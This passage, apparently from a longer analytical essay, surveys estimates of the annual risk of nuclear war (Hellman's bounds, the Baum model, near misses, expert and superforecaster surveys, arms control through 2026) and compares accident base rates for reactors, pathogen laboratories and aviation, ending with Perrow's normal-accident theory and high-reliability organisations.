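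Hellman has since come to prefer a cruder argument, which he gives in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*. He says that a 10 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war must be too high, because the chance of surviving sixty years of mutual deterrence would then be less than one in 500. He thinks 0.1 per cent is too low, because present policies could then run for about a thousand years before a full-scale war. That leaves 1 per cent as the estimate to the nearest power of ten, which covers a range of roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent. Hellman has informally asked about a thousand people, and the vast majority agreed with both limits.

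Anyone can check the upper limit against the record, but the lower one depends on a feeling that a thousand years is too long. In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), Hellman supports the lower limit by estimating that a millennium would include about ten crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis and a hundred lesser ones. Leaving the lesser ones aside, the risk is 0.1 per cent a year if each of the ten has a 10 per cent chance of ending in full-scale war, but only 0.01 per cent a year if each has a 1 per cent chance. So the estimate again depends on how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was.

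### Fourteen ways a nuclear war could start

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett wrote their paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, and tried to cover every route to nuclear war between states. Their model divides the routes according to what the attacking government believes. It may know that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons and strike first anyway, or it may wrongly believe that it is already under nuclear attack and "retaliate". The total rate is

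λ = (λT × PT) + (λF × PF)

where λT is how often a threat arises that could provoke a deliberate first strike, PT is the chance that such a threat does provoke one, λF is how often a government falsely believes it is under nuclear attack, and PF is the chance that it then launches.

The deliberate branch contains six scenarios, because a direct war between nuclear powers, a proxy war or a crisis short of war could each escalate either by someone's choice or against everyone's wishes. As an example of unwanted escalation, NATO ships hunting submarines in a conventional war might have unintentionally threatened the Soviet nuclear forces based nearby, giving Moscow a reason to use those forces before losing them.

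The mistaken branch contains eight scenarios. In four of them, a bomb explodes and a government blames the wrong state. The cause is an accident at home, an accident abroad, an unauthorised launch or theft, or a terrorist group's own weapon. In the other four, nothing has exploded, but a government mistakes a military exercise or a harmless rocket for an attack, or a technician's error or a faulty component sets off a false alarm.

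Baum and colleagues describe an earlier model of false alarms in the United States, in which an alarm has to pass through three conferences, each more senior than the last. Any of them can stop the alarm, and the final one briefs the president. An alarm is more likely to get through during a crisis. Crises also produce more alarms, because both sides hold exercises and watch each other more closely, so all four terms in the equation tend to rise together.

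The paper lists 60 historical incidents, from the bombing of Hiroshima to the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, and matches them to the scenarios. It gives no probability of nuclear war, because that would require estimating how close each incident came to nuclear war, and the authors judged that any numbers they chose would be largely guesswork. They also warn against reading much into the number of incidents of each kind. American incidents dominate the list partly because historians have better access to American records.

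### How close the close calls were

Historians know more about the submarine B-59 than about most near misses, but they still disagree about what happened. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the submarine to the surface near Cuba. The crew had been out of radio contact and didn't know whether war had started, and the temperature on board had passed 120 degrees Fahrenheit (49 degrees Celsius). The Americans didn't know the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. In one version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. Baum and colleagues also report a second version, in which Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky but the submarine never came close to firing.

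Hellman suggests that, if the first version is correct, there was around a 25 per cent chance that the torpedo would have been used, because one of the two officers wanted to use it. If the second version is correct, the chance should be close to zero. One disputed memory from forty years later can therefore change the estimate for the whole crisis.

The same day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace over the Arctic. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to bring it home. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear-armed missiles instead of their ordinary ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan has noted that the only remaining control over those missiles was each pilot's discipline. The Soviet fighters never reached the U-2 or met the American fighters.

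Other alarms came in peacetime. In 1979 a technician at NORAD, the North American air defence command, mistakenly loaded a training tape of a simulated attack into a working computer. In 1995 Russian warning systems picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like an incoming missile, and Baum and colleagues write that Russia nearly launched nuclear weapons in response.

Two surveys of such incidents come to opposite conclusions. Patricia Lewis and colleagues (2014) argue that many came quite close to nuclear war, while Bruno Tertrais (2017) argues that none since 1945 has come close. The two sides can agree on nearly all the facts and still disagree about what would have happened if one detail had been different. If Arkhipov had been on another submarine, the alarming view is that Savitsky would have fired, because nobody else on board had the standing to stop him. The reassuring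 view is that Savitsky would have calmed down by himself or after another officer talked to him, and that even if he had fired a torpedo at a destroyer, Kennedy would not have had to attack Moscow.

Near misses are also ambiguous because an alarm that officers correctly dismissed is evidence both that alarms occur and that officers dismiss them. If a hundred independent alarms had occurred and officers had stopped every one, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that officers would fail to stop a given alarm would be about 3 per cent. But nobody has a hundred comparable cases, and the alarms that matter most are the few that came during a crisis.

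### Survivors as biased witnesses

The historical record may also mislead because, if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Baum and colleagues, drawing on work by Milan Ćirković and others, argue that the true risk is therefore higher than the record suggests.

Out of 1,000 worlds with a 1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war, about 448 would get through eighty years without one. With a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent, about 992 would. If any nuclear war kills everyone in its world, all the people still alive in both groups will have seen eighty years without nuclear war. On this reasoning, they can learn nothing about the risk from that record, because they would have seen the same record in either group.

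The effect is much weaker if most people survive. If a nuclear war kills 20 per cent of the population, about half of the living in the high-risk worlds now remember a war, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the low-risk worlds. A record without nuclear war then favours the lower rate by 2.0 to 1, compared with 2.2 to 1 in the ordinary calculation. If a war kills 99 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.01 to 1, and the record provides almost no evidence for the lower rate. Someone who agrees with Scouras that no credible nuclear war would kill everyone can mostly ignore the correction when estimating the chance of war, but it still applies to the chance of the rare war that leaves almost nobody alive.

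Some philosophers reject the correction even for total extinction, arguing that being alive is itself evidence of low risk. In the example, the low-risk worlds contain more than twice as many inhabited planets, so a person who knows only that they exist should already think they are more likely to live in a low-risk world. This shift exactly cancels the bias, so the ordinary calculation stands. The dispute is unresolved and extends to many questions besides nuclear weapons.

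Counting crises avoids part of the problem, because the survivors of a dangerous century can still observe its crises and false alarms, the first two steps in Hellman's chain. But they can't learn from their own history how often such crises end in extinction.

### What experts and forecasters expect

Because the record settles so little, researchers have also asked people for their judgement. In the largest such survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well at predicting political events in earlier tournaments. The median expert said 5 per cent, the median superforecaster 1 per cent, and a sample of the American public 10 per cent.

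The participants filled in two surveys a month apart. The median participant spent nine hours on them and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. Those who gave higher estimates pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of weapons to more countries and the decay of arms control. Those who gave lower estimates stressed that deterrence had worked for a long time and that most governments act rationally.

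Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys and converted their results to yearly rates. The last two rows below show the 2024 results converted the same way, over twenty years.

| Who made the forecast | Year | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts | 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts | 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% |
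| 12 experts on catastrophic risks | 2022 | Nuclear weapons cut world population by a tenth by 2100 | 0.11% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | The same | 0.05% |
| 110 experts | 2024 | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters | 2024 | The same | 0.05% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions, since a single bomb counts as an attack but would probably not kill a tenth of humanity. Hellman's 1 per cent refers to full-scale war, while the experts' 0.25 per cent includes much smaller wars, so the gap between them would be wider if both referred to full-scale war.

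Even the lowest estimates imply a substantial risk over a long period. At a constant 0.05 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths would be 5 per cent in a century and 39 per cent in a thousand years. At the experts' estimate of 0.25 per cent, it would be 22 per cent in a century and 92 per cent in a thousand years. Such a war would not necessarily end humanity, but it would mean that management had failed.

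Experts in the survey also assessed ways to reduce the risk, and their median estimate was that six modest policies together would halve it. The two policies they favoured most were a secure network for leaders to talk during a crisis and a review by each nuclear power of how an accidental launch might happen. The median estimate of the chance of adoption was only 15 per cent for each. Even if the policies halved a constant yearly risk, the average time until a nuclear war would only double.

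There is reason to doubt such forecasts. Superforecasters earn the title on questions that resolve within months or a few years, so they can learn from their mistakes. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment, points out that nuclear weapons are used too rarely for anyone to learn this way. It mentions eight forecasters with excellent records who estimated in March 2022 the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London within a month. Their highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

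The study's researchers ran three workshops in 2024, with 36 experts in total, on possible crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each scenario began with twenty-five deaths. The participants estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate from each stage to the next: a hundred further deaths, a nuclear alert, nuclear use in the region, and an attack on an American state. Their answers still differed enormously. The researchers attribute this more to disagreement about how wars escalate than to faults in the method, and they found it useful to see exactly where the participants disagreed. One disagreement was about whether anyone could control events after the first nuclear explosion, which is the last step in Hellman's chain.

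Serious estimates of nuclear risk for the same year can differ widely, as they did during the war in Ukraine. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on a forecasting project, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, wrote that the world had been playing nuclear Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and was now pulling the trigger once for every year of the war. With a six-chamber revolver, that is a risk of 17 per cent a year, nearly fifty times the forecasters' figure. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that President Putin was 50 per cent likely to order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops in Kherson. That forecast was conditional and concerned smaller weapons, so it doesn't contradict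 the others. It apparently led to a diplomatic effort to warn Moscow, which suggests that such estimates can influence governments even when nobody can tell which is right.

### How low the risk would have to be

In 1957 Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied what chance of an accidental nuclear explosion the country should accept. Its standard was that the expected number of deaths from an accidental explosion should be no higher than the number of Americans who die in natural disasters each year. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained Sandia's report through a freedom of information request and gave it to Hellman, who described it in an article for the Federation of American Scientists.

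The expected number of deaths from an accident is its probability multiplied by the deaths it would cause, so the acceptable probability falls as the accident gets worse. Hellman applied the rule to full-scale nuclear war, which the report itself did not do, and got a limit of about 0.0005 per cent a year, or one war in 200,000 years. At that limit, a war that would kill 100 million Americans accounts for 500 expected deaths a year. Hellman's own estimate of the risk, 1 per cent a year, is 2,000 times the limit. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05 per cent, which is for a much smaller catastrophe, is 100 times the limit.

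The rule is only one possible standard. It gives no extra weight to the loss of a whole civilisation beyond the immediate deaths. It also ignores any lives that nuclear weapons save by preventing wars, which defenders of deterrence would consider central to the comparison. Still, few people who worry about nuclear weapons would call the rule too strict, since it treats the destruction of a country as no worse than an equal number of expected deaths from storms and floods. At 0.0005 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war within 10,000 years would be about 5 per cent.

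Vinton Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, thinks nobody needs such figures. In *An existential discussion*, written with Hellman, he borrows Hellman's image of a stranger who sits down beside you in an explosive vest and explains that he isn't a suicide bomber, because the buttons that detonate it are in Washington and Moscow. You would leave at once, without asking for the annual probability. Cerf also fears that people will twist numbers to support whatever they already want. But the image assumes the vest does nothing useful. Someone who believes it keeps other attackers away would need to know how often such vests go off.

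### Arsenals and treaties at the end of 2026

For management to last indefinitely, the danger has to keep falling. The clearest sign of progress since the Cold War has been the shrinking number of weapons. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimates that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from the 13,410 that Cerf gave for September 2020. But almost all of that fall came from Russia and the United States dismantling warheads they had already retired. The usable stockpile was 9,745, about 130 more than SIPRI had estimated a year earlier, and Russia and the United States own about 83 per cent of it.

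Around 4,000 warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of them are on high alert, ready for launch at short notice. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, report that China may now put a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime, which it used to avoid, and that it is building an early-warning system. Such a system makes a surprise attack less tempting to an enemy, but it also means that one more government could receive a false alarm.

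The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but the United States had not replied to the offer when the treaty expired. Liang (2026) reported at the time, in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, that Washington wanted a new and better agreement instead. Days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

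No treaty had followed by December. Jeffrey Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, writes that Russia still promises to respect the old limits for as long as the United States does, and that Washington has never formally answered the offer. Daryl Kimball, in an editorial for the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), says Trump turned it down. Either way, neither country is under a legal limit, and the two no longer exchange official figures on their forces, so outsiders have to rely more on estimates.

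On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they set out no steps towards limits. The association's Daryl Kimball is unimpressed, because the same three countries, along with Britain and France, have held nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. In one small change, President Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

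Jeffrey Lewis proposes a modest next step in which the United States, Russia and China would each promise to stay below the New START limit of 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. They are already below it, at roughly 659, 540 and 492 respectively, and satellites could do most of the checking. He concedes that the promise, which is meant to buy time, would not cap warheads.

Fewer limits do not automatically mean a higher chance of war. A government with 1,000 warheads can start a nuclear war as easily as one with 4,000, and the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025 had nothing to do with New START. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and then, according to SIPRI, both sides took steps to avoid escalation. The incident could support either side of the argument about near misses. But without limits, inspections and regular talks, governments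 have fewer ways to reduce the risk, and there is little sign of anything like the 20 per cent yearly improvement in Garwin's series.

### Whether failure is only a matter of time

Robert McNamara, defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, drew this lesson from it in the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003): "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". His argument holds even if war is unlikely in any particular year. If people go on making mistakes for as long as they have the weapons, and the chance of a mistake leading to war does not shrink towards zero, the cumulative probability of war approaches certainty over time.

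The first premise is hard to deny, but the second is open to challenge because people can make mistakes matter less. Leaders can install hotlines, keep warheads apart from missiles, require two people to turn two keys, or take weapons off alert. McNamara's conclusion fails if such improvements keep coming fast enough, but it holds if they stop or if governments reverse them in bad times. Another former defence secretary, James Schlesinger, said in 2009 that the United States would need its deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". That could be true even if McNamara is right about the result.

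Joseph Nye, the political scientist whose article in The Strategist quotes Garwin, disputes the inevitability argument. Besides the point that one year's events change the next year's odds, Nye says that only a purely accidental war behaves like a coin toss, and that such wars are rare. He adds that an accident might stay limited and frighten governments into reducing the danger. He also draws some comfort from 1962, when even a slight prospect of nuclear war deterred Kennedy, although the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Kennedy settled for a compromise that included quietly removing American missiles from Turkey.

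Nye accepts nuclear deterrence only if governments use it purely for self-defence, never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, limit harm to innocent people, and reduce both the near-term risk and their reliance on the weapons over time. The risk is hard to remove because, as he points out, weapons that could never be used would not deter anyone, so a government that wants to deter has to keep some real possibility of using them.

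Nye argues that the living owe later generations roughly equal chances of survival, which does not require zero risk. But equal chances for every generation would mean a constant risk of war, and so a war eventually. His position therefore depends mainly on his own condition that the risk should fall, which is a stronger demand than equal chances.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further than Nye. In Baum and colleagues' summary of his long debate with Scott Sagan, Waltz argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war close to zero, because a leader who starts one can expect to lose his own cities and nothing he could win would be worth that. Sagan replied that wars can also start through accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation.

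Waltz's argument is about what the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's model calls PT, the chance that a threat provokes a deliberate strike. The argument is strongest when a leader has accurate information and time to think. It is much weaker when a president believes that missiles are already on their way, because the threat of retaliation can't deter someone who thinks he is retaliating. It also doesn't fully cover a submarine captain who has lost contact with his government.

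Reducing one part of the risk can also increase the other. Baum and colleagues give the example of keeping missiles on high alert, which discourages a deliberate attack by making the missiles harder for an enemy to destroy on the ground, but leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false. To lower the total risk, a government has to know which danger is larger, but nobody has managed to measure the probabilities.

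## Accident rates in reactors, laboratories and aviation

Failures of reactors, laboratories and airliners, unlike nuclear wars, have happened often enough to count. Societies have kept all three technologies after learning that they can kill. To turn that history into a *base rate*, meaning how often an event has happened per unit of exposure, an analyst has to decide which failures to count, what to divide them by and which years to include. Those decisions can change the rate more than tenfold.

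### Reactor meltdowns, predicted and observed

In 1975 the engineer Norman Rasmussen and his team finished a study of reactor accidents for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They used *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which analysts add up the chances of every sequence of faults they can think of that could end in a meltdown. According to the physicist Alvin Weinberg's *Beyond the Technological Fix* (1978), Rasmussen estimated that pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, would have 5 meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

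Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared such predictions with the actual record. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and eight of them had suffered serious core damage: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima in Japan (2011). That is one per 1,906 reactor-years, or about ten times Rasmussen's rate. If Rasmussen's rate had applied to all these reactors, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.76, and the chance of eight or more about 1 in 700,000. A single tsunami wrecked all three Fukushima reactors, so it may be fairer to count them as one event, which reduces the total to six. The chance of six or more would still have been only about 1 in 7,000.

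The comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen because he studied American reactors, while the Saint-Laurent reactors were gas-cooled and Chernobyl had a Soviet design. His team also gave no figures for meltdowns caused by earthquakes, fires or floods, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide published by the NRC (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). American light-water reactors had one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, there was a 17 per cent chance of at least one in that time, so the American record is compatible with his estimate.

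The rate depends heavily on which reactors and accidents go into the count:

| What the analyst counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage, all commercial reactors | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 reactor-years |
| The same, with Fukushima as one event | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 reactor-years |
| Large releases of radioactivity only | 5 | 15,247 | 3,049 reactor-years |
| Core damage, American light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 3,840 reactor-years |
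| Core damage, boiling-water reactors of Fukushima's general type | 3 | 1,900 | 633 reactor-years |

Siu and colleagues object to all such worldwide averages because they treat reactors as interchangeable. Risk estimates for American plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and plants change over the years, often because of an earlier accident. The NRC therefore prefers to assess each plant separately. Risk estimates from recent assessments average about 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the same as Rasmussen's figure. Siu and colleagues call the match largely a coincidence, since the newer assessments include the earthquakes, fires and floods that Rasmussen left out.

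Manufacturers' figures for their newest designs are far lower. Westinghouse estimated about 5 core-damage accidents in 10 million reactor-years for its AP1000, and Areva about 7 in 10 million for its EPR. Raju argues that the accident record rules out rates this low, even if safety has improved exponentially over time or varies between regions. A really new design might still be much safer than past reactors, but nobody could confirm that by waiting. By the rule of three used earlier for space habitats, confirming Westinghouse's figure would take about 6 million reactor-years without an accident. The world's reactors accumulate about 450 reactor-years each year, so this would take some 13,000 years.

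Raju uses Fukushima's backup power to show how such estimates go wrong. If each of the site's thirteen diesel generators had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of twelve failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled twelve at once. Such "common-mode" failures, in which one event disables several backups, limit the value of redundancy, and they are easy to miss because the arithmetic looks reassuring without them.

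Analysts seem to estimate single parts of an accident more accurately than whole accidents. Siu and colleagues note that early assessments, which relied on expert judgement, overestimated how often the events that start accidents occur. The larger errors came from sequences that nobody had thought to list, or from causes that disabled several safeguards at once.

### Weinberg's calculation

Weinberg, who had spent much of his career promoting nuclear power, accepted Rasmussen's rate of 5 meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one meltdown every 200 years, which he thought acceptable. He then imagined a world that used 50 terawatts of power and got three quarters of it from reactors. It would need roughly 10,000 reactors, and one would melt down every two years. Weinberg called the rate "probably too high" for a system that large.

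| Number of reactors | At Rasmussen's rate | At the observed rate of 8 in 15,247 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One every 200 years | One every 19 years |
| 449 (the world total at the end of 2021) | One every 45 years | One every 4 years |
| 10,000 | One every 2 years | Five a year |

As in Sotos's model of many actors, a safety level that is good enough for a small industry is too low for a large one, even if every operator is equally careful. To limit meltdowns to one in 200 years, each of the 10,000 reactors would have to be a hundred times safer than Rasmussen estimated. In *The future of nuclear energy*, written after Three Mile Island, Weinberg (1981) made a lower accident probability a condition of any major commitment to nuclear power.

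The industry never grew to anything like that size. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts in just over 19,000 reactor-years to the end of 2021. It uses a wider definition than Raju's and gets almost the same rate. It also argues that today's risk is well below the historical average, which is plausible, but the accident record alone is weak evidence for this. Between 2013 and 2021, reactors ran for about 3,800 reactor-years without core damage. At Raju's observed rate, there would have been two accidents on average and a 14 per cent chance of none, so the lack of accidents could easily be luck.

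### Infections and escapes from laboratories

Many accidents have been recorded at laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, but there is no accident rate for these laboratories. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, databases and news reports. They found 309 people who caught infections in laboratories, eight of whom died, and sixteen escapes of a pathogen from containment. In twelve of the sixteen, the pathogen got past the building's outer barrier.

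Three of those twelve involved SARS, the respiratory virus whose epidemic ended in July 2003. Over the following nine months it escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The first two escapes infected one person each. In Beijing the virus infected eleven people, and the authorities traced 747 people who might have been exposed. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from old, damaged drainage pipes at Pirbright in southern England and infected cattle on nearby farms. The largest outbreak on the list began in 2019 at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, where staff had used expired disinfectant. It infected 10,528 people with brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people normally catch from livestock.

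One of the deadliest known escapes happened before the period this survey covers. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for over a decade, which shows how easily a government can keep an accident out of the statistics.

Most omissions probably have more ordinary causes. Harper and Ross (2023), in *Lab accidents and biocontainment breaches*, found that many countries don't require laboratories to report accidents, and that existing reports often lack detail. Of the 309 infections, 238 were in the United States, which is unlikely to have had three quarters of the world's laboratory infections. A single salmonella outbreak, mostly among students and laboratory staff, accounted for 109 of the 238.

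The total also depends on how thoroughly people search for infections. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the period by about three years, to 2024, and found 712 infections instead of 309. Unless those three years were unusually bad, most of the increase must have come from a wider search. In 1951 two American researchers surveyed about 5,000 laboratories directly and found 1,342 infections, including 39 deaths. Blacksell and colleagues think better equipment and practice have made accidents less frequent since then, but they warn that published cases may be only a small fraction of the total.

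Sixteen known escapes in 22 years is a minimum for the whole world. Calculating a rate per laboratory would require a complete list of accidents, as well as how many laboratories worked with each pathogen and for how long. Without this information, a safety officer can't tell whether a given laboratory should expect an escape every hundred years or every hundred thousand.

An average over known cases may also miss the accidents that matter most. The list doesn't include Covid-19, whose origin is still in dispute. If that pandemic began in a laboratory, one accident killed far more people than all sixteen listed escapes combined.

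### How flying became safer

Airlines have the best record of the three. The management scientist Arnold Barnett and his co-author Jan Reig Torra calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight would die on it. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, gives their results:

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
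| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell 39-fold in about half a century, or roughly 7 per cent a year. The figures show no sign yet of a level below which it can't fall, though Barnett remarks that people might expect one.

Airline crashes are now so rare that one year's figures mean little. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, two more than its five-year average. It found one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

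Even in aviation, the number of fatal accidents depends on definitions. For 2025, ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives four, using the UN aviation agency's narrower category of scheduled flights. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers only larger jets and gives three. The Airbus count leaves out that year's worst disaster, the Air India crash that killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet determined the cause.

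Airbus credits much of the long improvement in aviation safety to technology. It sorts jets into four generations and calculates each generation's fatal accidents per million flights over a ten-year period. The latest rates are 2.45 for the first generation, 1.11 for the second, 0.14 for the third and 0.04 for the fourth. The third generation introduced displays of the aircraft's position and alarms that warn of rising ground, and crashes of working aircraft into terrain fell by 87 per cent from the previous generation. The fourth added computers that stop pilots from pushing the aircraft beyond its limits, and accidents from loss of control fell by 91 per cent.

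Airbus makes most of the fourth-generation aircraft in service, so it has an interest in this explanation. But Airbus also credits changes in how people work. In the 1980s airlines began to train crews to share information and challenge each other's mistakes, and later they set up formal systems for finding hazards before they cause accidents.

From 2018 to 2022, the risk of death per boarding in the group of countries with the worst air safety record was 36.5 times that in the group with the best, according to MIT News. Airlines in both groups buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so differences in training, maintenance and oversight probably explain much of the gap.

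### Learning from failures that people survive

Aviation becomes safer by learning from its failures. The rest of the industry survives each one, so investigators can study the wreck, the flight recorders and often the crew's own account. They publish their findings, regulators make every airline change the part or procedure involved, and the next few years of flights show whether the change worked.

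A near miss can start the same cycle. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. Downer explains in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that nobody died largely because the seats beside the hole were empty and passengers were still wearing their seat belts. The American regulator grounded similar aircraft the next day.

The cycle depends on having many failures. ICAO counted 85 accidents of all kinds in 2025, so airlines have about eight every five weeks. Reactors had eight core-damage accidents in total by the end of 2012. An airline regulator can see within a few years whether a new rule has helped. At Raju's rate, another eight damaged cores would take about 34 years, and it would take about that long to tell clearly whether reactors had become safer.

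Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that tests and models should not be enough for engineers to establish near-perfect reliability, because even the most rigorous assessment can miss errors. Jetliners nevertheless appear to have achieved that reliability. Their long service record provides evidence that tests can't, and few other dangerous technologies have a comparable record.

Reactor engineers have few meltdowns to learn from, and have partly made up for this by studying smaller events. Rasmussen's team gave little attention to fires until one broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Analysts then built detailed fire models and added them to later assessments. Siu and colleagues also describe how French analysts, without an accident to prompt them, calculated that core damage could be as likely while a reactor is shut down as while it runs at full power. Other countries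 then began to check for this too. Engineers can therefore learn without a disaster, but nobody can be sure that analysis has found every way one could happen.

Learning from accidents also fails when people don't do the work. IATA found that only 63 per cent of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 met the international rules, and only 19 per cent in Africa. ICAO lists fixing known safety problems among national regulators' weakest areas. If this happens in aviation, the industry with the best record, secretive military organisations may well do worse.

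### Normal accidents and high reliability

In *Normal accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will always have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them, because they are both *complex* and *tightly coupled*. A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see. It is tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. In such a system, he argued, several small faults will sooner or later combine into a large one.

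Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, retells Perrow's story of a coffee maker on an airliner. A fault in this simple device led to the loss of the landing flaps, the reverse thrust and the anti-skid system. The pilots braked hard, the brakes caught fire and failed, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Everybody got out. Perrow calls the accident normal because a system of this kind will produce something like it from time to time. Collins stresses that Perrow didn't mean such accidents are frequent or predictable.

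Perrow noted that safety devices had themselves started an alarming number of accidents, because each one adds parts that can interact. This is an argument against relying on management alone, and Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

A group of researchers based mainly at Berkeley disagreed, arguing that a complex system can be very safe if the right people run it. They studied organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the main practices these organisations share: keeping independent backups for important tasks, letting the people closest to a problem act on it, recruiting and training for a culture of safety, rehearsing failures in simulations and learning from near misses.

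Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This case should favour the high-reliability school, because the armed forces had large budgets, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. If Perrow's kind of failure occurred even there, it would be hard to dismiss elsewhere.

Since no accidental nuclear explosion had happened, Sagan searched formerly classified archives for close calls and found many that outsiders had not known about. *Limits of safety*, a summary of the research, gives three reasons why safety was limited. Extra safety devices often created hidden ways for several things to fail together, tight coupling let one failure spread quickly, and people protected their own units and careers, which made it harder to learn from mistakes. The last reason is Sagan's main addition to Perrow's work, because the high-reliability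 school depends on learning from mistakes.

Sagan found that some units hid their near misses, which undermines the idea that these organisations reliably learn from them. The high-reliability school can still reply that the safeguards worked, since every close call ended safely.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the high-reliability findings carry over to complex, high-risk systems. The cases studied give some reason for this doubt. An aircraft carrier's crew practises the same landing thousands of times and can wave off a bad approach, whereas a crew that must respond to a nuclear attack has never done it for real.

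Perrow's theory has a different weakness. It predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, so it would fit one accident a year or one every million years. Airliners are complex and fairly tightly coupled, yet their risk fell 39-fold. Perrow could still be right that the risk will never reach zero, but for a catastrophe that matters only if it happens within humanity's lifetime, people need to know the rate.

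### Choosing a comparison for a catastrophe that can happen only once

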